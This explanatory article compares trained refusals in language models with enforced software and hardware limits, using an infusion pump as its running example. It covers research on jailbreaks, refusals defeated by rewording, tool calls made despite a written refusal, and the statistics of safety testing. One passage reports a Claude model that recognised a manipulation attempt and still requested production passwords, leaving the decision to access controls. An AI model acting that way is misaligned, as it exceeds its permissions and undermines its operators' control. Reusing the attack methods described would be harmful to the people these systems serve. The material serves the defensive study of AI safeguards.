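# Trained refusal and guaranteed limits: what it would take for an AI system in a high-stakes setting to be unable to do something

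## How refusals, enforced limits and guarantees differ

Trained refusal and enforced limits are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence system from doing harm. Trained refusal is a tendency that developers instil in a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, though not with certainty. An enforced limit is a component outside the model that makes an action impossible whatever the model outputs, such as a payment program that rejects every transfer above a fixed sum. Hardware-level refusal is an enforced limit built into a physical device or circuit, such as a switch that cuts the power to a machine when its door opens.

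The distinction mattered less when language models only wrote text for people to read, but companies now connect them to databases, payment systems and industrial equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that run pumps, valves and generators.

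A hospital infusion pump uses a motor to push a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose that a language model reads the patient's chart and proposes the rate, and that someone, by malice or mistake, asks it for a lethal one. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, the pump's software may reject the rate because it exceeds a set maximum. If the software fails too, the motor may be unable to turn fast enough to deliver that rate. A cleverly worded request can change what the model proposes, but it has no effect on the software's check of the rate against the maximum or on the motor's gearing.

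### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the user's request and its own answer so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of small steps:

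$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A refusal is also an answer of this kind. The model has no separate switch for refusing, and training can only make refusals more likely.

Developers train models to refuse in two stages, which they usually mix. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example requests with good replies, including refusals, and adjust it to make those replies more probable. In preference training, they reward the answers that people or other models rate more highly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model by today's standards, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the same model from before its safety training. It answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully, but when they supplied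 the first few words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. So the model could already continue a refusal before safety training, and most of what the training had to add was the opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training would stop at the first words of a refusal. Training corrects a model where its predictions are poor, and once an answer begins with "I cannot", the rest is easy to predict, so there is little left to correct. Suppose that, before this training, the model gives the right next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$ at every position past some point. The paper shows that the training signal for the model's predictions there is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the model's parameters affect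 its raw scores. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so does the signal. In the two Llama models measured, the probability rose sharply after the first words, but the paper treats values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is just $C$, which rules out nothing. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, while the measurements support the weaker claim that a model tends to continue with whatever kind of answer it has begun.

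A refusal learned this way is a habit of wording, and it may not govern anything else the model does. An agent is a language model that can use tools by writing tool calls, structured lines with a tool's name and settings, which other software then carries out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, along with requests that the models should have refused. In some runs, the model refused in its final answer after its tool calls had already done the forbidden thing. There were 219 such cases even when the instructions told the model to check authorisation before calling any tool. When the instructions instead encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few of these cases, the model may have been exploring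 and refused once it saw what it had fetched, but a real database would already have released the records.

Open models show the same gap. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took harmful requests that five open models had refused in chat and posed matching ones with tools available, including one that drafts medication plans. Between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe call, depending on the model. The tool versions named specific tools, so part of the gap may come from wording. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports cases of open models issuing the call and then declining in words, even when the harmful request was plain and included no jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past the safeguards).

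Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that accompanies refusal, and in four of the five models it weakened when tools were present. Restoring the pattern prevented only some of the unsafe calls, and mostly because the model then made no call at all. In the pump's case, a transcript could show the model declining to recommend a rate it had already sent to the pump, and a reviewer who saw only the transcript would count that as a success.

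### What surrounds the model

Developers combine training with other safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safety classifiers, smaller models that check requests and outputs during a conversation and block what they score as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these alongside the model's own training and a later review of usage for patterns of misuse. In a follow-up post, Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who may use a model at all. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners.

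A classifier sits outside the model and can stop an answer, but it is also a learned model, so its output depends on how a request is phrased and it falls short of an enforced limit. To allow for its errors, Anthropic uses a "safety margin" that makes it block many requests that are probably harmless, and accepts that this causes more false refusals (blocks on requests that should have gone through). The company also calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Access controls are closer to a hard limit because an account without permission gets no access whatever its owner types, although they don't limit what a permitted user does. Logs are reviewed after the event, so a review can lead to an account being closed but can't prevent what has already happened, such as a pump running too fast.

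An enforced limit needs something other than the model to make the final decision. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) calls a language model "a useful proposer but a poor place to store final authority." In the arrangement it describes, trusted software treats the model's proposal only as data, looks up the relevant facts in sources it trusts, and then allows or rejects the action. For the pump, the software would read the patient's weight from the hospital record rather than from the model's message, calculate the ceiling, and check the proposal against it.

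In one run of Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, Claude identified the prompt as a manipulation attempt in its reasoning and resolved not to go along with it. It then went ahead anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and requested four production passwords and keys. An enforcement program blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded. Across the whole experiment, enforcement had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. But under neutral instructions, it cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The first author wrote the enforcement library, so an independent replication would be welcome. Still, these results are what one would expect from a limit that acts on the outcome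 without changing the model.

### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee is a claim that a named event cannot happen for any input that a named attacker can supply, given stated assumptions. For the pump, the guarantee might be that it will not exceed its ceiling, whatever rate the model proposes. This would hold against anyone who can type to the model or alter the documents it reads but cannot open the case, provided that the flow sensor works. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a more formal guarantee, with a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, a model of the world for judging those effects, and a proof that covers all inputs and that others can audit. It also accepts a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, which is a weaker claim than impossibility but often the only one achievable.

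If nobody has specified the event a safeguard must prevent, nobody can tell whether it failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic classed as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government put export controls on the model. The parties hardly disputed what the model had produced, but they had no agreed statement of what it must never produce. Anthropic has since published a detailed list of what its classifiers should and should not block.

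Testing falls short because testers can't try every input. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the case of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, only for users to get around its precautions within a day. The testers' findings could still have been correct for every prompt they tried.

The attacker is easy to forget because a claim about a limit can sound complete without one. A software limit that holds against anyone typing to the model does not stop a technician who can edit the limit. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which deals with safety rules that rest partly on fallible components such as classifiers, assumes an attacker who can influence the instructions and data that an agent receives but cannot invalidate the paper's assumptions about how often those components fail. Without that second condition, an attacker could search for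 inputs that fool the classifier, which can make the promised probability meaningless.

An assumption left out of a guarantee causes harm when circumstances change. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely in a group. Similarly, two infusion pumps that each stay below a safe ceiling can together overdose a patient if both feed the same vein, because whoever set the ceiling assumed one pump.

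### Four questions about reliability

When a hospital asks whether such a system is reliable, it may be asking whether the system answers the same way twice, how often it refuses, whether it always refuses, or whether an outsider can check. People treat these as one question, but they can have different answers.

Language models often fail to give the same response to the same input because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build randomness into the output. Operators can often turn the randomness down, but consistency doesn't make a model safe, since a consistent model could propose the same lethal rate every time.

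Most published figures report how often a safeguard works. Anthropic said that a new classifier it trained blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but this is the company's own figure and covers only one technique. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, cites a monitoring system called ProbGuard that cut unsafe behaviour by about 65% in household tasks, and cautions that such probabilistic assurance may not suffice where safety is critical. A system can also score well by not acting. A pump controller that never proposed a rate would have a perfect score but would treat no patients. In Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral condition, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six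 models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

A good record doesn't show that a system will always refuse, because that depends on every possible input, including the ones nobody has tried. A limit can also be sound without others having a way to confirm it. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong, but a patient's family has to take that on trust. A hospital engineer can at least check the motor's top speed in the pump on the ward, using a measuring cylinder and a stopwatch.

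### Harm by action and harm by information

This works for the infusion pump because a lethal dose on the screen hurts nobody until the motor runs, and the pump can block it before then. Any harmful action that has to pass through a device can be blocked in the same way. A device limit can't stop harm done by information, which is complete once someone has read the text. If the model explains to a would-be poisoner how to tamper with an infusion pump, a dose limit on the model's own pump doesn't prevent the harm.

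Cartagena and Teixeira draw nearly the opposite contrast, arguing that people can filter or ignore a harmful text, while a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage the moment it runs. They are right about timing, and a filter can hold text back before anyone sees it. But the filter has to judge what a passage would enable its reader to do, which is harder than comparing a rate with a ceiling, as the pump's software does. The same account of a software flaw can help one reader repair it and another exploit it. Anthropic says that context separates legitimate from harmful work in its high-risk category, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the text contains very little of that information.

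A program can control a model's access to some information. For example, the model has to make a tool call to read a patient's record in a database, and the program can deny that call. Enforcement of this kind reduced the leaks in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. The model needs no tool call to use knowledge it absorbed in training. Unless people are kept away from the model altogether, whether it reveals that knowledge depends on trained refusal and on classifiers.

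## Why a repeatable answer is not a guaranteed one

Engineers use the word "deterministic" for two different properties, and a vendor who promises a deterministic model may be offering the one that does less for safety. A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. A guarantee instead requires every output to have a given property, whatever the input. Write $f(x, r)$ for the output when the input is $x$ and the circumstances are $r$, where $r$ covers everything the user doesn't supply, such as random numbers and the load on the server. Then:

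$$\text{repeatable:}\quad f(x, r) = f(x, r') \ \text{ for all } x, r, r'$$

$$\text{guaranteed:}\quad P(f(x, r)) \ \text{ for all } x, r$$

Here $P$ is the property, such as "the rate is below the ceiling", and $x$ ranges over the inputs the attacker can supply. The result of rolling a die, for instance, is not repeatable, but it is guaranteed never to be a seven.

### Why answers vary with the randomness off

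A language model's next-token probabilities come from a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ and a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token. At temperature zero, the software takes that token without a random draw, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

In practice, a model run at temperature zero often doesn't give the same answer every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New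 York" and 8 with "New York City".

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

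A language model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the number of requests in a batch changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and its low-level programs, called kernels, divide up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are. A prompt sent at a busy hour can therefore go through a different order of additions from the same prompt sent at night, which can change the rounding. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Engineers often blame the chips instead, because their many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because a graphics processor (GPU) that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly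 the same result each time.

The company fixed this with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, would not have made them identical, because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Other circumstances can change an answer too. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied prefix caching, in which a server reuses its earlier work on the opening of a prompt. It ran every request alone so that batches could not vary. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. A different GPU or software version can also change the result. Many large models contain a router that sends each token to a few of the model's sub-networks, and a rounding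 difference can change which ones it selects when the choice is close. If a provider replaces a model but keeps its name, the same prompt also goes to a different system.

Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. A near-tie between possible words there could therefore decide whether the model refuses, which matters much more than whether a biography says Queens or New York City. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

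At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Some of this is measurement error, because the labelling model sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. That accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Unstable refusals were much more common for requests about copyright than for any other kind, and the 15 requests about self-harm were the most stable. All four models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

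### Why a repeatable refusal can fail on a new wording

Suppose a hospital uses the special kernels, freezes every version and gets the same answer to each prompt every time. Its model refuses "set the morphine to a lethal rate" today and will refuse it next year. But if someone changes a few words, the model receives different tokens and calculates different scores, and the highest-scoring token may no longer begin a refusal. The kernels fix the order of the additions but don't change the trained weights (the numbers the model learned in training), which determine which wordings the model refuses.

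Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with 2,000 prompts that look risky but are harmless. They generated five rewordings of each and kept about 10,000 prompts that passed their checks. They ran the models at temperature zero and compared each refused prompt with the most similar ones that the same model had accepted. The models accepted some wordings and refused close paraphrases. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% of prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. The check for matching meaning was rather lenient, so some paraphrases may make a different request, and run-to-run variation could explain a few of the inconsistent refusals.

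These were all false refusals, which are a nuisance but rarely dangerous. The same weakness can also lead a model to comply when it should refuse. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the international expert report of that name, notes that users can get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Repeatability does stop an attacker from getting a harmful answer by repeating a refused request. Larsen looked at the 454 pairs of a model and a request in which the model had complied at least once, and estimated that an attacker would typically need about two attempts to get a harmful answer, though some of these were requests the model usually answered anyway. Against a perfectly repeatable model, the attacker has to find a new wording. Once he finds one that works, it works every time, and on every other copy of the model with the same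 settings.

A phrase filter, which searches a text for listed words and blocks any match, has the opposite strengths. If a hospital's filter lists "lethal dose", no message containing those characters will reach the model, and an engineer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code. But "enough that he won't wake up" gets through, and so does "lethal  dose" with two spaces, while a nurse who asks how to avoid a lethal dose is blocked. The filter does guarantee that it will block an exact spelling, but the hospital needs to block messages by their meaning, and exact rules for that are much harder to write.

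Anonto and colleagues labelled their results with a test of this kind, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained cues such as "can't" or "sorry". *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) lists refusals that such a test could miss, including "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" When Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier trained to judge what a text means, scored the list, it gave that sentence an average safety score of 0.962, compared with 0.999 for a standard refusal. But on at least one prompt, the two scores differed by 0.98, almost the whole scale. The classifier recognises most rewordings, which a phrase filter can't do, but it isn't certain to recognise any particular one.

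The left-hand column below gives, for each system, the property that is guaranteed.

| | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeatable** | The cue-word test of Anonto and colleagues: the same text always gets the same label, and any answer containing a listed cue counts as a refusal | Qwen3-235B with the kernels from Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 identical answers, but no limit on what a reworded prompt may produce |
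| **Not repeatable** | The models tested by Larsen at temperature 1: the wording varies, but the software stops every answer at 512 tokens | Qwen3-235B on ordinary serving software: 80 different answers to one prompt, and no limit on what they may contain |

The 512-token cap is a trivial limit, but it holds however erratic the model is, because the software counts tokens and stops at 512. If the property were refusal instead, Larsen's models would belong in the right-hand column.

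### Models fixed in silicon

The Canadian company Taalas makes chips with an AI model built into them, which might be expected to provide a guarantee. The US chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional, according to Kosmo's *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien*. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* describes Taalas's first product, the HC1, which has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, wired into its circuits.

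On ordinary hardware, the weights are data in memory, so an intruder who controls the server can replace them with a version trained not to refuse. The weights on a hard-wired chip can't be overwritten in this way. *Ankhdjet* (2026) describes an open-source tool for designing such chips. The tool puts the weights entirely into the pattern of metal connections, so changing them requires producing a new mask, the stencil used to print that pattern.

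This protects the weights from tampering but doesn't make the model refuse more reliably. The circuit still calculates a score for each possible next token, and a refusal still depends on those scores. In Larsen's experiment, the label changed for 27.3% of the harmful requests over the 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B on GPUs. The chip's figure could be higher or lower, because Taalas compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits each, which Bajic acknowledges lowers the quality of the answers. Although the whole model is hardware, the HC1 has no hardware-level refusal, because no part of the circuit makes a harmful answer impossible.

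The chip's behaviour is also not completely fixed, because the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust what the built-in model does. Someone who can load an adapter may be able to weaken the refusals without changing the wiring, so an operator who relies on fixed weights has to control the adapters too.

Fixed weights also preserve the model's flaws. If someone finds a wording that gets past the refusals, the operator can add an adapter or an outside filter, or order a new chip, which Bajic says takes two months. *Exstill* (2026) proposes a chip that fixes the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) but loads the weights, so a new model doesn't need a new chip. That makes repairs easier, but it also means an intruder could replace the weights.

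### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a model proposed a dangerous rate for an infusion pump. If the hospital has kept the full input, the weights and the exact software, an engineer can replay the request and get the same proposal. She can then delete one sentence from the patient's chart and run the request again. If the rate changes, that sentence contributed to the error. On an ordinary server, the change might have come from other requests in the batch, and she would need many runs to find out which.

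The same reasoning applies to regression tests, in which developers rerun a fixed set of prompts after every change to see what broke. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. A team that updated its model and its serving software together could easily blame the wrong one for a change in scores.

If a system's answers are repeatable, an outside auditor with access to the weights can rerun a logged request and check whether the two answers match exactly. A mismatch means that the log, the model or the settings are not what the operator claimed. Without repeatability, the operator can always attribute a mismatch to server load.

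Such tests have to use the real product's settings. Larsen's Llama model changed its label for 5.1% of requests at temperature zero but for 23.6% at temperature 1, so consistent results at zero are weak evidence about a product that samples at 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, arguing that variation is essential to how these models work. That seems too strong as an objection to using deterministic inference to replay an incident, but it is a fair reason not to judge a model by one answer per prompt.

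Repeatability also slows the system down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds on the default software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, although SGLang's developers measured performance with prefix caching switched off. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a deterministic answer could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. It proposes generating answers at full speed, then checking and redoing only those that have to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a standard shape, which keeps most of the fast kernels in use.

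If a hospital saves money by running its live system on ordinary software and keeping a deterministic copy for investigations, the copy might not reproduce the answer an engineer wants to explain. The two systems might add numbers in a different order.

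## What a measured refusal rate can prove

A hospital that can't get a guarantee from its supplier will probably get a test result instead, such as "the model refused all 1,000 dangerous requests". This is evidence about the model, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model complies with a request it should refuse with some unknown probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen none can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean run would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the largest believable $p$ satisfies:

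$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 refusals in 1,000 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To lower that bound to one in a million, she needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

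An AI company can run three million prompts, but making them independent is harder. Test designers often enlarge a set by rewording its questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, used 7,725 queries, made from 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. Suppose a set like that produced no failures. If the model always treated a question's paraphrases alike, the tester would in effect have 309 trials, and her upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1% instead of 0.04%. Models sometimes accept one wording and refuse another, so the right bound lies somewhere in between.

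Someone also has to judge the answers. A grading program that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand would raise 3,000 false alarms over three million trials, and a person would have to read them all. A program that can't recognise some kind of harmful answer is worse, because it will count those answers as safe however often the model gives them. The count also applies only to the version tested, so if the developer retrains the model, the earlier trials don't measure the new version's refusal rate.

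### Small rates and many tries

At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. That assumes every request could cause a failure. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, the same model fails about once a day.

One persistent user can also turn a small rate into a likely success. If each try has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is:

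$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If a model fails to refuse once in every 1,000 tries on average, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. By the rule of three, a tester would need the same number of trials, with no failures, to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

A 0.1% failure rate could arise in two ways. The model might have a small chance of complying with any wording of a request, in which case an attacker can keep sending the same message. Or one wording in a thousand might always work while the rest never do. Resending a failed message would then be useless, but trying 1,000 different wordings chosen at random would still give the attacker a 63% chance of success. A model that always responds the same way to the same message can only fail in the second way.

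### The rates other industries ask for

Engineers in other fields have long set numerical limits on how often a safety system may fail. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, covers most industries apart from avionics and medical equipment (Ladkin 2011, *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*), so it would not govern an infusion pump, but its scale is a useful comparison. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits the probability of failure each time the function is needed. For a function that works continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour. The table adds how much failure-free testing the rule of three would require for each limit.

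| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

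Judged only by its failure rate, a safeguard that stops 99% of dangerous requests is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and build the system, so a good test score alone would not qualify the safeguard for a level.

Aviation is stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for civil airliners of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, a figure that excluded software faults. Even at that rate, they point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

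### Why testing runs out

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

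Testers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the target this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, but the remaining bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

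Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If she starts with no view about the failure rate and sees no failure in $t_0$ hours, the probability that the system survives another $t$ hours is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Without strong prior reasons to trust a system, an evaluator who has seen it run for 1,000 hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, she must either test for a billion hours or start with such reasons. A good development method could be one, but if a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of success.

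Mechanical engineers can test a part under more stress than it will meet in use. A hoist that holds two tonnes will also hold one, so a single test covers all the lighter loads. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, software usually lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than above some level of stress. Prompts, too, have no equivalent of load that a tester could increase. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the advice to "build it in hardware instead" when the hardware would be just as complex, since a complicated circuit can contain hidden design faults just as a program can. A thermostat made from a strip of two metals is easier to trust because it is simple.

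The million-year figure doesn't carry over directly to language models. It assumes that engineers test a flight controller in real time, at ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate a much shorter time for a system that seldom acts but is quick to test. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 31.7 years, and testers with 100 machines could cut that to about four months. Butler and Finelli set such cases aside because real-time control systems are rarely like this, but a model that proposes a drug rate once an hour might be.

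*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the testing equipment and whatever judges the answers can be trusted. They also denied setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other authors often credit them with one. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

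IEC 61508 doesn't resolve the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. It also recommends stricter development practices at higher levels, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still couldn't agree on how much reliability those practices deliver.

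### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

All these sums assume that the test prompts resemble the ones the system will receive. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this assumption explicit when they equate a learned model's error rate with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508:

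$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[\text{the model fails on } x]\; O(x)$$

The first term is 1 if the model fails on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The second, $O(x)$, is the operational profile, the probability that input $x$ comes up in use. A tester who samples from ordinary traffic estimates this sum for ordinary users.

An attacker has a different profile from ordinary users. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets the model to propose a lethal dose. A tester who tries three million random prompts has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and she would then correctly report that the rate is below one in a million. But an attacker who finds that prompt will send nothing else. For him, $O(x)$ is 1 for that prompt and 0 for every other, so the failure rate is 100%. The tester's result measures how common the dangerous prompts are, but a hospital facing an attacker needs to know how hard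 they are to find. A prompt can be extremely rare in ordinary traffic and still take an expert only an afternoon to find, so developers also report how many hours hired attackers spent looking.

Bensalem and colleagues think a machine learning model is unlikely to be free of such prompts, because failures in machine learning are "too easy to find". Engineers do sometimes argue that a small conventional program has no such failures.

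### Forecasting the worst prompt

Even without an attacker, a developer would want to know what a thousand test prompts imply about the next hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce the harmful behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful. If a model always refuses one prompt and refuses another 999 times out of 1,000, testing each prompt once will usually show two refusals, even though the second has an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

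The forecast uses only the ten most dangerous test prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly what one would expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

The constants $C$ and $c$ come from fitting those ten prompts. If the probability is written as $10^{-k}$, $k$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million ($k=6$), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 ($k=4$). The factor is two thirds, so the worst in 10,000 should have $k \approx 2.7$, or about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 should have $k \approx 1.8$, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

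To check such forecasts, the researchers had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling answers takes a lot of compute, so they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, that rose to 86%. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores.

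A harmful answer can take many forms, so the researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would get a harmful answer more than half the time. In another experiment, they found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably, because many small chances added up.

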